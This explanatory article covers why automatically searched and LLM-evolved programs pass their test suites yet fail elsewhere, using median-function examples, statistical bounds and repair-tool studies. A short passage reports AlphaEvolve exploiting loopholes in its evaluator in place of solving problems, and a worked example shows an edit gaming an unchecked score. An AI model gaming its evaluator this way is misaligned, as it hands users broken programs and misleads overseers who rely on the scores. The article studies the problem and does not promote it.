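# Limited test suites in evolved and automatically searched software: why programs pass their tests and fail elsewhere

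## What does a test suite tell a search about a program?

In automated program search, a computer generates many versions of a program, runs each on a set of tests, and builds new versions from those that score best. Programmers and researchers use it to repair bugs, to make existing software faster and, now that large language models (systems trained on text, including code) can write usable programs, to look for new algorithms. The score depends only on what the tests check, so a version can score best and still be wrong in cases they leave out.

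### Tests, oracles and coverage

A function that takes three numbers, a, b and c, and returns their median, the middle one by size, should return 2 for (2,1,3). *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) divides a test into four parts: an input, the program under test, the output that the program produces, and an oracle, which decides whether that output is right. A stored answer can serve as the oracle here because anyone can work out the median of three small numbers. The oracle is harder to provide for most real programs, because nobody knows the right outputs in advance and working them out by hand takes a lot of work. Testers call this the oracle problem.

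An oracle can be based on a written specification, a second program that does the same job, an earlier version of the software, or a person's judgment of the output. The choice limits what a test can detect. If a tester records what the code does today as the expected answer, the test will catch later changes but, as Mughal and Bilal point out, not existing bugs. People can also disagree about what the software should do. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) rejects the usual assumption that each program has a single true oracle, because one engineer's oracle may differ from another's.

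A test suite is a set of inputs, each with a check on the result. This one has three tests:

- (1,2,3) must give 2
- (3,2,1) must give 2
- (0,5,9) must give 5

The one-line program `return b` passes every test in the suite but fails on (2,1,3), where it returns 1 instead of the median, 2. In every test, the median is the second input, so the suite cannot distinguish a program that finds the median from one that returns its second input.

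Testers often describe a suite by its code coverage, the share of a program that the tests execute. Line coverage counts the lines that run in at least one test. Branch coverage counts the outcomes of each decision, so an `if` needs one test in which its condition is true and another in which it is false. Path coverage counts whole routes through the program. Two independent `if` statements in a row need only two tests for full branch coverage, but four for full path coverage. The program `return b` has one line and one path, so one test covers it completely.

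### The search loop

A search over programs repeats five steps:

1. Propose new candidates, usually by editing programs that the search already has.
2. Run each candidate on the tests.
3. Turn the results into a score, for instance the number of tests passed.
4. Keep the candidates with the better scores and drop the rest.
5. Go back to the first step, until a candidate passes everything or the time runs out.

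The evaluator is the script that runs and scores candidate programs, and a test suite is the simplest kind. *Repairing Automated Repair* (2023), a set of UMass lecture slides, simplifies the loop further for bug fixing: make a small change to the program, check whether the tests pass, and repeat if they don't.

Suppose the search for the median function holds a half-finished candidate, `return min(max(a,b), c)`, which takes the larger of a and b, then returns the smaller of that number and c. It gives the right answer on (1,2,3) and (0,5,9), but on (3,2,1) it returns 1 instead of 2, so it scores two out of three. An edit then produces `return b`, which scores three out of three. The search keeps `return b`, discards the other candidate and stops.

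The search discarded the better program. Three different numbers can stand in six orders, and the discarded candidate is right for four of them, while `return b` is right for two. The suite happens to contain only rising and falling sequences, the two orders that `return b` handles. The discarded program was also one step from a correct one, `return max(min(a,b), min(max(a,b), c))`, which would have earned the same three points as `return b`. The search receives only three pass-or-fail results for each candidate, normally added up into one number. Selection treats two programs with the same results as equal, so which one the search ends up with depends on which it finds first.

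So it matters who proposes the edits, and this is the main difference between four families of methods that otherwise run the same loop.

| Method | Starting point | Source of the edits | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic programming | A population of random or very simple programs | Random changes, and recombination of parts from different programs | Results on the tests |
| Genetic improvement | Software that already works | Small edits to the existing code, mostly random | Speed, memory or energy use, with outputs compared against the original's |
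| Automated repair | A program with a bug and at least one failing test | Random edits, ready-made fix templates or a trained model | Tests passed |
| Evolution driven by language models | A first program from the user | A language model that receives earlier programs and their scores | Whatever the user's evaluator returns |

GenProg, an early and much-studied tool, repairs C programs using genetic programming. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) describes how it works. The tool takes a buggy program and a suite in which some tests pass and some fail. The passing tests represent behaviour that the repair must preserve, and the failing ones expose the bug. GenProg uses the test runs to estimate which statements are at fault, then deletes code or copies in code from elsewhere in the program, since a programmer who got something wrong in one place has often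 got it right in another. A weighted count of passed tests guides which patches go into the next round. A related tool, TrpAutoRepair, doesn't keep a population of patches. It tries one random edit at a time and abandons a patch at the first failed test.

In the newer systems, a language model proposes the changes. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which presents an open-source system of this type, describes such models as "mutation operators" on a population of programs. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) write out its loop in six lines of code in *AlphaEvolve*. The system draws a parent program and a few others from a database, builds a prompt from them, gets a proposed change from the model, applies it, runs the evaluator on the result, and stores the new program with its scores. The user writes the evaluator and marks which blocks of code the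 system may alter. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems, and in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* they describe the same division between a generator that produces variants and an evaluator that gives them numerical scores. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, commercial users supply code that already works but needs to perform better on metrics they choose, which is close to what genetic improvement has always done.

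Language models change which programs a search proposes. A random edit is unrelated to the program's purpose, whereas a language model's prompt can include a description of the problem, relevant papers and the scores of earlier attempts. A model given the word "median" may well write a correct median function on the first try. But the selection step works as before. If a correct function and `return b` are both in the database with a score of three out of three, the score gives no reason to prefer the correct one.

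### Plausible programs and correct programs

Program repair researchers call candidates like `return b` plausible. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) defines a plausible patch as one that produces correct outputs for all inputs in the suite that validates it. More generally, a program is plausible if it passes every test that decides its acceptance. A correct program does what its users intended on all valid inputs, including untested ones. If the oracles are right, every correct program is plausible, but a plausible program can be badly wrong.

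Finding out which plausible programs are wrong in this way requires tests that played no part in the search. The usual approach is to split the tests into search tests, which guide the loop, and held-out tests, which are used only at the end to judge the result. A program overfits to the tests if it passes the search tests but fails on other valid inputs. Repair researchers took the term from machine learning. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) identifies incomplete search tests as the essential cause.

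Smith and colleagues document a real case with the median function. Their programs were homework from an introductory C course, and each assignment came with two independent test suites. For the median, the instructor had written seven tests from the task description, and the researchers had generated six more from a reference solution. One student's function failed (2,0,1) in the generated suite and (8,2,6) in the instructor's, and passed every other test. GenProg then searched for a repair using the six generated tests and found a patch that passes them all.

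The patch removes one of the student's conditions and adds a rule that returns the third number if the second is smaller than the first. This rule makes no sense as a way to find a median. The patch passes the tests because three of the six inputs contain a repeated number, and for those an earlier line returns the answer before the new rule runs. Of the other three inputs, only (2,0,1) has a second number smaller than the first, and its third number happens to be the median. On the instructor's tests, the patched program now gets (8,2,6) right, but it returns 8 for (6,2,8) and 2 for (8,6,2), when both answers should be 6. It passes five of the instructor's seven tests, one fewer than the student's version.

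With the same six tests but a different random seed, GenProg produced a second patch, which keeps all the student's conditions and returns the third number when none of them holds. Smith and colleagues find this patch reasonable except for some equality checks left over from the student's code, which they call incorrect. That seems too harsh, because when two of three numbers are equal, their shared value is the median. The checks therefore do no harm, and the second patch is right on every input. GenProg thus produced both a correct program and a broken one from the same suite, and both passed every test.

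Held-out tests are only another sample. If the held-out tests for the running example were (4,5,6) and (9,7,2), `return b` would pass those as well. *Patch Quality and Diversity of Invariant-Guided Search-Based Program Repair* (2020) lists as a threat to its own results that a patch may overfit to both suites, and notes that a careful reading of the code or a formal proof may give stronger evidence. Failing a sound held-out test shows that a program is wrong, but passing only makes it somewhat more likely that the program is correct.

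### What a suite can leave out

A suite can fall short in at least three ways, and a fix for one of them may do nothing for the others.

- Code that no test executes. An otherwise correct median function contains the line `if (a == b) return 0;`. No test in the running example has a equal to b, so the faulty `return` never runs.
- Code that runs without a check on its result. A test calls the function on (2,1,3) and confirms only that it does not crash. `return b` gives 1, and the test passes.
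- Results checked on too few inputs. The three original tests execute all of `return b` and compare every output with the right answer, and the program is still wrong.

Coverage records only which code runs, so a coverage report can reveal code that never runs but not a missing check. *A Brief Survey on Oracle-based Test Adequacy Metrics* (2022) names this as one of coverage's major limitations. An oracle can also be present but too weak. Suppose the test on (2,1,3) only requires the answer to be one of the three inputs. The median always meets this requirement, but `return b` does too, even when `b` is not the median.

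The shortage of inputs is the hardest of these to notice, since everything in the suite looks in order. The chance that a wrong program passes depends on how the inputs were chosen. The problem occurs well outside toy examples. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in their work with AlphaEvolve, in which the system exploited loopholes in the evaluator instead of solving the problem. One source of loopholes was checking a condition only at separate points when it had to hold over a whole range. For example, a function that is supposed to be positive everywhere can be positive at each point checked and negative between them.

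Tests that compare only outputs can miss problems with a program's running time, memory use or security. For example, a median function could start at the smallest of its three inputs and count up by one until at least two of the inputs are at or below the counter. It would return the right median for any three integers and finish at once on the running example, but it would need two billion steps for the inputs zero, two billion and four billion. Checking the output for every possible input would not expose this problem unless someone also measured the time. Excessive memory use can go undetected in the same way. A function could also return the right median while sending its inputs to a stranger's server, and comparing outputs would not reveal this.

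In *AIChilles*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden weaknesses in 30 programs that language models had evolved for computer-systems tasks such as scheduling jobs. They searched for valid inputs on which each evolved program did worse than the human-written original. Most of the 49 distinct weaknesses they found concerned running time (25) or memory (11), and the rest were failures of correctness (7) or lower-quality solutions (6). Because they were searching for bad inputs, the counts show that such inputs exist, not how often a user would run into them. One evolved program, which assigns AI models to graphics processors, rescans all the other processors for every processor it considers, so doubling the number of processors roughly quadruples its work, while the original's work would only double.

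An evaluator can also measure running time. AlphaEvolve accepts several scores at once, and Novikov and colleagues describe an option in which a separate language model grades candidates on qualities that are awkward to compute, such as simplicity. But the user has to think of a property before the search can select for it, and this is particularly difficult for security because it is hard to list in advance everything a program should not do.

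## Why can a wrong program pass every test?

A wrong program passes a test suite when it happens to give the right output for every input in the suite. The chance of this depends on how often the program is wrong and how many tests there are. A search tries many wrong programs, so it has many chances to find one that passes.

### How many wrong programs survive

Suppose a program gives the wrong output on a fraction e of the inputs its users might supply. A tester draws inputs independently at random from the same source and knows the correct output for each. The program passes one test with probability 1 − e and all n tests with probability (1 − e)^n. A program that fails on one input in ten therefore has a 35% chance of passing ten tests.

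If a search tries N such programs, N(1 − e)^n of them pass every test on average. For N = 10,000, this formula gives the following numbers of wrong survivors:

| Each program fails on | 10 tests | 100 tests | 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 input in 10 | 3,487 | 0.27 | practically none |
| 1 input in 100 | 9,044 | 3,660 | 0.43 |
| 1 input in 1,000 | 9,900 | 9,048 | 3,677 |

A hundred tests rule out almost every program that fails on a tenth of its inputs, but more than a third of the programs that fail on a hundredth of their inputs pass all hundred. A payment system that mishandles one transaction in a hundred makes 10,000 mistakes in every million transactions.

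The error rate matters far more than the number of candidates. If each of 10,000 candidates fails on one input in ten, 88 tests bring the average number of candidates that pass them all below one. If each fails on one input in a hundred, it takes 917 tests. With a million candidates at that lower error rate, it takes only 1,375.

When only one program is tested, passing every test is decent evidence that it rarely fails. A program that fails on 3% of inputs passes 100 random tests less than 5% of the time, so a programmer who writes one function, then draws 100 tests and sees it pass them all, has good reason to think it fails on less than 3% of inputs. The same result is much weaker evidence after a search. Among 10,000 programs that each fail on 3% of inputs, about 476 would pass all 100 tests, and the search could return any of them.

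### Programs shaped by the tests

The calculation assumes that the candidates exist before anyone draws the tests. A search breaks this assumption after its first round, because it builds new candidates from those that scored well. In the extreme case, it produces a program that stores the answers to ten test inputs and returns zero for everything else. If that program is wrong on 99% of inputs, the formula gives it one chance in 10^20 of passing ten tests. But it is certain to pass all ten, because the search used the test results to build it.

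The usual solution is a bound that covers every program the search could ever reach. Call this set H and the number of programs in it |H|, and fix H before drawing any tests. The argument has three steps, in which ln is the natural logarithm and exp the exponential function:

1. A program in H that is wrong on more than a fraction e of inputs passes n random tests with probability at most (1 − e)^n, which is never more than exp(−en).
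2. The chance that at least one such program passes is no greater than the sum of their separate chances, and so no greater than |H| × exp(−en).
3. Requiring this to be at most some small number d, and solving for n, gives n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/d)) / e.

Here d is the risk the tester will accept of drawing an unlucky set of tests. With at least n tests, the probability is at least 1 − d that every program in H that passes them all is wrong on at most a fraction e of inputs. Because the guarantee covers all these programs at once, it holds however the search chose its program.

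There are 2^100 programs that are 100 bits long, so ln|H| is about 69.3. For e = 0.01 and d = 0.05, ln(1/d) is about 3, and the bound is 72.3 / 0.01, or about 7,230 tests. Almost all of that comes from the size of H, because a single program fixed in advance would need only about 300. A 100-bit program is only about twelve characters of text. For programs of 1,000 characters, at eight bits each, the bound rises to about 555,000 tests.

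If programs can be long enough to store the test answers, no number of tests is enough. Storing n yes-or-no answers takes about n bits, so ln|H| is at least 0.69n. The bound then requires n to be at least 0.69n/e, which is impossible for any e below 0.69.

The bound is conservative, though. It counts two differently written programs separately even if they behave identically, and it allows for a search that always picks the worst program that passes. With fewer tests than the bound requires, a search may still return a good program, but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

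In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025) use a version of the error bound for programs whose length isn't known in advance. ("ERM", empirical risk minimisation, means choosing the program with the fewest errors on the examples.) The number of examples it requires grows roughly in proportion to the program's length, while the number of possible programs grows exponentially. They calculate that there are about 1.2 × 10^21 ten-character strings from a 128-character alphabet, far too many to try. If a ten-character program fits 200 random examples, the bound guarantees, with 95% confidence, only that the program is wrong on less than about 28% of inputs.

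### How reliable is the first program that passes?

Many searches stop at the first candidate that passes everything. How far to trust that candidate depends on what else the search was producing. Let c be the share of candidates that are correct, and f the share of wrong candidates that pass. If every correct candidate passes, an accepted candidate is correct with probability

c / (c + (1 − c)f).

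Suppose 1% of candidates are correct (c) and 5% of wrong candidates pass the suite (f). Of 10,000 candidates, the 100 correct ones pass, and so do 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones. Although the suite rejects 95% of wrong programs, only 100 of the 595 programs it accepts are correct, or 17%. For 90% of accepted programs to be correct at the same c, the suite could pass only about one in 900 wrong programs.

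Generating more candidates doesn't raise the chance of ending up with a correct program above 17%. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for this chance after a given number of attempts, when the program is chosen at random from the accepted candidates. With c = 1% and f = 5%, the chance is 1% after one attempt, 7.7% after ten and 16.8% after a hundred. By the hundredth attempt, there is a 63% chance that the search has produced a correct program, but the tests can't distinguish it from the wrong ones that also passed. In simulations based on measured results for programming-contest problems, Iyengar found that stopping at the first accepted candidate did about as well as using the whole budget, while using 5 to 25% less of it.

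If some wrong programs can pass, a suite that rejects half of the correct ones lowers the share of passing programs that are correct from 17% to about 9%, by the same formula. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, consider such rejections less of a problem, since one can generate more candidates until a correct one passes. That is right only if no wrong candidate can pass in the meantime. Rejections of correct programs can be common. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in the checks of one benchmark for coding systems, of which 24 rejected correct work and only two accepted wrong work.

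### Resampling against imperfect tests

Stroebl and colleagues measured the ceiling with language models from 2024 and earlier. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises with a few tests each, and HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests to the same exercises. They accepted programs based on the original tests and used the extended ones as held-out tests. For most models they had at least 200 programs per exercise on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+.

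Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often than those from stronger models. For some of the weaker models, programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than a single, unfiltered attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model, so these models could not match GPT-4o's accuracy however many attempts they made. In one exercise, which asks for the positive numbers in a list, the model CodeGen-6B wrote a program that found the right numbers but cut off their decimals. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

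The effect came largely from exercises with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval+ exercises and 128 of 321 MBPP+ exercises, fewer than 90% of the accepted programs were correct.

They also found that accepted programs became less reliable as the number of attempts grew, even though each attempt is independent of the last. This happens because exercises differ in difficulty. A language model solves the easy ones within a few attempts, so the exercises left are mostly hard, and on hard exercises a larger share of the programs that pass are wrong. Their simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval assumes that 58% of exercises are easy, with 87% of attempts correct, and the rest are hard, with 13% correct. It also assumes that the tests accept a quarter of wrong programs. In this model, a program accepted on the first attempt is correct 84% of the time, compared with 58% on the second attempt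 and 42% on the third.

So it can be better to give up early, even if attempts are free. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the third attempt in this example does more harm than good on average. Stroebl and colleagues ran the same comparison on real samples. When they set the harm of a wrong program at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they tested, and it was zero when they set the harm high enough.

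The models and their ranking are out of date, but the ceiling still applies because it follows from the formula for any generator whose wrong programs sometimes pass. The size of the gap in this study, though, depends on two sets of small exercises. The researchers treated programs that passed the extended tests as correct, which can only make the accepted programs look better than they were. They also dropped some exercises whose tests seemed faulty, though they report that including the ones where the two sets of tests conflicted made little difference.

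Iyengar later reused the HumanEval samples from Stroebl and colleagues and found that, across 17 models, the wrong programs of stronger models passed the original tests more often, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication, though it seems to contradict the earlier result. The two studies measured different things. Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong. Both results can be true because strong models write few wrong programs. Suppose a weak model is right 5% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass. Then 78% of its passing programs are correct. If a strong model is right 85% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, 95% of its passing programs are correct.

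Replacing the model in a search with a better one will probably improve the accepted programs, but the old test suite will catch a smaller share of the mistakes the new model still makes.

### Plausible and correct patches in real programs

All these results depend on how many wrong programs pass the tests for each correct one. Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, counted them for real bugs. They studied two repair tools, SPR and Prophet, on 69 bugs in eight large open-source programs. The tools make the same kinds of edits but try them in a different order. For each bug, Long and Rinard varied how many statements the tools could edit and how complicated the edits could be, which gave 16 search spaces. For 24 of the bugs, at least one of these spaces contained a correct patch. On those 24, they ran both tools for up to 12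 hours per search and recorded every patch that passed the tests, not just the first.

Thirteen of the 24 bugs were in php, the interpreter for the PHP language, which came with 8,471 tests. The other programs had between 12 and 773. With its standard search space, Prophet found the following numbers of patches:

| | Plausible patches | Correct among them | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| php (13 bugs) | 285 | 18 | 6.3% |
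| Other programs (11 bugs) | 2,564 | 7 | 0.3% |

Outside php, a passing patch picked at random would have been wrong more than 99% of the time. Long and Rinard attribute php's better results to its larger test suite. That is plausible, and for three of the php bugs every passing patch was correct. But the programs and their bugs also differ, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to the tests.

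The experiment with larger search spaces is better controlled, because the bugs and the tests stay the same. The largest space let Prophet edit ten times as many statements as the standard one and use more complicated conditions and expressions. For php and the other programs together, the results were:

| Prophet's search space | Bugs with a correct patch in the space | Correct patch passes first | Wrong patch passes first | Nothing passes in 12 hours |
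|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| Largest | 24 | 6 | 11 | 7 |

The larger space contained correct patches for five more bugs, but the first patch Prophet returned was correct for nine fewer. Some of the drop came from having more patches to test in the same 12 hours, and the rest came from wrong patches that passed the tests before Prophet reached a correct one. Allowing more complicated conditions, but no extra statements, raised the number of plausible patches outside php from 2,564 to 10,968, while the number of correct ones fell from seven to six.

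### Do well-chosen tests escape the argument?

Real testers rarely draw inputs at random, and a well-chosen input can reveal more than thousands of random ones. The earlier median function goes wrong only when its first two inputs are equal, so a tester who thinks to try equal inputs catches the fault with one test. If the inputs were random whole numbers from one to a million, the first two would match once in a million tests on average, and it would take about three million tests to have a 95% chance of catching the fault.

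But the formula doesn't apply to tests chosen in this way, because it assumes that the tests are drawn at random from the same source as the inputs the program will face. Passing 100 chosen tests shows that the program avoids the mistakes the tester thought of, and the tester may have missed the same case as the programmer. *Verification Trap* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models wrote both programs and tests, and the tests helped to choose among 64 candidates. When the tests shared a false premise about the task, going from 5 to 30 tests made almost no difference to the number of wrong choices on HumanEval+ and reduced it only modestly on MBPP.

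A more systematic approach is to choose inputs on which the surviving candidates disagree. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, develop a way to do this for a user who knows what a program should do but can't write it. A language model writes candidate programs, and the method runs them all on a large random set of inputs without answers, then groups the programs that agree on every input. The user gives the right output for the input that is expected to reveal most about which group is correct, and the method discards the candidates that got it wrong. It repeats this until a single group holds more than half of the remaining probability.

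Choosing the questions can greatly reduce the number of answers needed. Suppose the language model initially gives the correct program a probability of one in a thousand, and every answer rules out at least half of the remaining probability. Their theorem shows that nine answers are then enough. Random testing with e = 0.01 and d = 0.05 would need about 990 answers for a program with that starting probability. The candidates must still run on those 990 random inputs, but this is often much easier than working out the right answers. The guarantee holds only if no wrong group starts with a higher probability than the correct one. If one does, and it agrees with every answer the user gives, the method returns it.

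Chan and Cotterell tried the method on CodeARC, a benchmark of 1,114 Python functions that a model must reconstruct from examples of inputs and outputs. In most settings it did better than a language model that chose its own questions. With Olmo3-7B and ten starting examples, for instance, the share of functions recovered rose from 11% to 33%. With Ministral-8B, it did worse. They also compared different rules for choosing the questions while keeping the rest of the method the same. Their rule needed the fewest rounds, but the final programs were about as accurate as with the other rules, including random choice.

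### Do searches that favour likely programs escape it?

The bound for 100-bit programs gives equal weight to all 2^100 of them, although most are gibberish. A real search tries some programs much sooner than others, perhaps short ones or ones that resemble what people write.

The bound can take this into account. Before the tests are drawn, each program in H gets a weight w, with the weights adding up to one, and a share wd of the accepted risk d. The same three steps then give a separate requirement for each program, n ≥ (ln(1/w) + ln(1/d)) / e. If all the weights are equal, w is 1/|H| and this is the earlier bound. For a program with a weight of one in a thousand, 990 tests are enough instead of 7,230. This version goes back to a 1987 paper by Blumer and colleagues, and Chan and Cotterell use it with a language model's probabilities as the weights.

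The weights must be fixed before anyone draws the tests, so probabilities from a model that saw the tests in its training data or prompt can't be used. The weights help only if they favour correct programs. For example, weights that favour short programs would rank `return b` above every correct median function.

There is good evidence that the right preferences help a great deal. SPR orders its patches by hand-written rules, while Prophet uses a statistical model of patches written by human developers. On the 11 bugs outside php, with the same standard search space and tests, SPR's first passing patch was correct for two bugs and Prophet's for five. A random choice among the plausible patches would have been right far less often. Results for language models point the same way. Singhal and colleagues gave a language model 200 labelled examples of a hidden rule, such as whether a number is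 prime, and had it propose programs. The system often recovered the exact rule, whereas the general bound allows 28% error even for a ten-character program. These cases were favourable because the rules were short and many were standard textbook problems that a language model is likely to know.

Language models can also favour the wrong program. On CodeARC, Chan and Cotterell compared the probability each model gave its preferred group of programs with how often that group was correct. For all six models, the group was correct far less often than its probability implied, so many searches stopped on a wrong program before the answers had ruled it out.

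A search that favours human-like programs raises c, the share of candidates that are correct, but it may also raise f, the share of wrong candidates that pass the tests. Software testers often assume that people write nearly correct code, and a nearly correct program fails on few inputs, so it passes most suites. If half of a search's candidates are correct and its wrong ones pass as often as GPT-4o's did on HumanEval, about 76% of the programs it accepts are correct, which is much better than 17% but still leaves nearly one in four wrong.

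## What happens to code that no test checks?

A search can damage behaviour that no test checks in three ways. In neutral drift, edits that don't change the score accumulate, and some of them do harm. Under efficiency pressure, the score improves when a program is faster, smaller or uses less energy, so removing work that no test checks improves it. In exploitation, the wrong behaviour itself improves the score.

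### One function, three kinds of damage

A delivery company might use this function to plan a driver's day:

```
def route(stops):
    if len(stops) == 0:
        return []
    for stop in stops:
        check_address(stop)
    return shortest_order(stops)
```

Here `check_address` reports an error if an address doesn't exist. Suppose every test supplies at least one stop and only valid addresses, and the evaluator gives a better score for a shorter route.

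- Neutral drift: an edit changes `return []` to `return None`. No test supplies an empty list, so the score stays the same. Software that loops over the result now crashes on days without deliveries.
- Cost pressure: the evaluator also rewards speed, and an edit deletes the loop that checks addresses. The function returns the same routes on the tests in less time, so its score rises. Misspelt addresses now reach the drivers.
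- Exploitation: an edit changes the last line to `return shortest_order(stops)[:1]`, which keeps only the first stop. The evaluator never checks that every stop is on the route, so a route of length zero gets the best possible score.

Whether an edit is neutral depends on what the evaluator scores. If the evaluator ignored running time, deleting the address check would be a neutral change.

To find out which process caused a loss, a researcher can restore the lost behaviour in the final program and run the evaluator again. If the cause was neutral drift, the score stays the same. If it was pressure for efficiency, the score falls because the program does more work, though its outputs on the tests stay the same. If it was exploitation, the score falls because the outputs change. Running times vary between runs, so detecting a small slowdown may take many measurements.

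Repeating the whole search can help show why behaviour was lost. Selection for speed and exploitation should tend to remove the same behaviour each time, while drift should damage different behaviour in different runs. If the losses become rarer when the researcher takes speed out of the score, selection for speed probably caused them.

### Why neutral changes build up

The idea of neutral drift comes from population genetics. In 1968, Motoo Kimura suggested that most accumulated mutations may have no effect on survival and spread by chance (recounted in Schulte, Fry and colleagues, 2012, *Software Mutational Robustness*). Biologists had previously thought that a mutation spread through a whole population only if it helped its carriers.

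A mutation is fixed once every member of the population carries it. Suppose a search keeps N programs, and each program in a new generation has a probability u of receiving a new neutral edit. The rate at which such edits become fixed follows in three steps:

1. On average, Nu new neutral edits appear in each generation.
2. If the search runs long enough, all later programs will descend from just one of the N programs in that generation. A neutral edit has no influence on which one, so each new edit has a 1/N chance of being in it.
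3. The number of neutral edits per generation that eventually become fixed is therefore Nu × 1/N = u.

Population size doesn't affect how often a neutral edit spreads to every program. A population of 1,000 produces ten times as many neutral edits as a population of 100, but each edit is only a tenth as likely to spread to every program. If u, the average number of neutral edits per program per generation, is 0.2, then one neutral edit spreads through either population every five generations on average.

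A neutral edit that spreads only by chance takes a long time to reach every program in a large population, and many searches stop much earlier. This matters little in software, because the user takes only one program. If each program has a single parent, the final program has one ancestor in each generation, and each ancestor had the same probability u of receiving a neutral edit. The final program therefore collects about u neutral edits per generation, whatever the population size.

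The analogy with biology fails because "neutral" means different things in the two fields. A neutral mutation doesn't affect an animal's survival in the place where it lives, while a neutral edit doesn't affect a program's score on the tests, even though users may supply very different inputs. Natural selection tends to remove seriously harmful mutations, but a search doesn't select against harm that its tests can't detect.

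Kimura's argument also assumes that neutral changes can survive on their own. In searches that replace a program only with one that scores higher, a neutral edit survives only if it arrives with an improvement. For example, a language model might speed up `shortest_order` and change its result for an empty list in the same rewrite.

### How quickly could the damage build up?

Suppose 20% of accepted edits touch unchecked behaviour, and 30% of those damage it. Each accepted edit then has a 6% chance of doing damage (0.2 × 0.3). The probability that all the unchecked behaviour is still intact after n accepted edits is 0.94^n, which is about 73% after 5 edits, 54% after 10, 29% after 20 and 5% after 50.

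The 20% and 30% are invented figures, and the calculation makes several assumptions:

- Every edit has the same chance of doing damage, whatever happened before it.
- No later edit repairs the damage.
- The 20 edits are all in the final program's own line of ancestors. Edits to programs that the search abandoned don't count.
- Damage to unchecked behaviour has no effect on whether the search accepts an edit.

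Relaxing the first two assumptions raises the probability that a program stays intact. If each edit also had a 1% chance of repairing earlier damage, the probability of being intact after 20 edits would be 34%. Differences between programs matter more. If half of all programs faced no risk and the other half faced a 12% risk per edit, the average risk would still be 6%, but about 54% of programs would be intact after 20 edits.

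### How many random edits pass the tests?

Schulte and colleagues measured programs' mutational robustness, the share of random edits that leave a program's test results unchanged. They used 22 programs: 14 ordinary ones such as the search tool grep and the database redis, four from a collection that Siemens created for research on testing, and four sorting programs. Every program passed all its tests at the start.

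Each edit copied, deleted or swapped a piece of code. The researchers edited source code statements and also assembly instructions, the low-level commands that a compiler produces. They made at least 200 variants with each kind of edit and counted a variant as neutral if it compiled and passed every test. They edited only code that the tests execute, since edits elsewhere would nearly always pass. If several variants compiled to identical code, they counted them only once.

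On average, 36.8% of the variants were neutral, and the lowest share for any program was 21.2%. Weak tests could explain such figures, so Schulte and colleagues compared programs with very different suites:

| Programs | Tests per suite | Share of statements executed | Neutral edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting programs | 10 | 100% | 26.7% |
| Siemens collection | 1,608 to 13,494 | 82% to 96% | 29.8% |
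| Ordinary programs | 5 to 360 | 38% on average | 43.7% |

They conclude that poor tests don't fully explain the neutral edits. The sorting programs support this, since about a quarter of the edits to them passed even though the tests executed every statement. But a much higher share of edits passed in the ordinary programs, and the table can't show how much of that difference comes from their tests rather than the programs themselves.

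The quality of the oracle matters. When the researchers tested only whether bubble sort, a simple sorting program, compiled and ran without crashing, 84.8% of edits passed, compared with about a quarter under the normal tests. A larger suite for the compression program bzip2 executed 71% of its statements instead of 36%, but the share of neutral source edits rose from 33% to 46%. A likely reason is that the larger suite exposed more code to the experiment's edits without checking that code's results closely.

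An edit that passes the tests may be harmless. Schulte and colleagues read 35 neutral variants of bubble sort and found that all of them still sorted correctly. Twelve printed different spacing, ten changed internal values that had no effect on the answer, and six did redundant work. But a sorting program has a short specification, and these tests covered it well, so there was little unchecked behaviour to damage. The researchers didn't examine variants of grep in this way, and its tests executed only a quarter of its statements. Their results therefore don't provide a measured figure to replace the 30% in the worked example.

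A later experiment covered larger programs and longer series of edits. In *Program transformation landscapes for automated program modification using Gin*, Petke, Alexander and colleagues (2023) edited frequently used parts of ten Java programs with up to 500,000 lines of code. Depending on the program, 12% to 34% of single-statement edits passed all the tests. Deletions passed most often, with a median pass rate of 30.2%.

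When Petke and colleagues applied five random edits at once, 2% to 6% of the resulting programs passed their tests. Five independent edits would all pass only 0.5% of the time (0.34^5), even at the highest single-edit pass rate of 34%. The observed rate is probably higher because some parts of a program tolerate almost any edit and others tolerate very few. If so, the constant rate in the worked example is unrealistic.

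A search that tests after every edit can move much further from the original program, because it discards failures along the way. Schulte and colleagues started with an insertion sort written in about 170 lines of assembly and kept only neutral variants at each step. After 250 steps, they had 100 programs that still passed every test, each 250 edits from the original.

### Why some changes never reach the output

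A test can detect a change only if the changed code runs, it produces a different value, and that difference reaches a result the test checks. Differences often disappear before then because many operations lose information. For example, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 both give 8, so code that uses only the sum behaves the same whichever pair the program added. Similarly, multiplying by zero gives zero whatever the other number is.

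In *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming*, Langdon (2022) measured this effect in ten programs evolved by genetic programming to produce the Fibonacci sequence. He disturbed their internal calculations about 9.7 million times, and 99.7% of the test outputs stayed the same. It made little difference whether he added one to a value or replaced it with a random number. The effect of a disturbance shrank exponentially with its distance from the output, falling a hundredfold over 14 to 23 nested operations on average.

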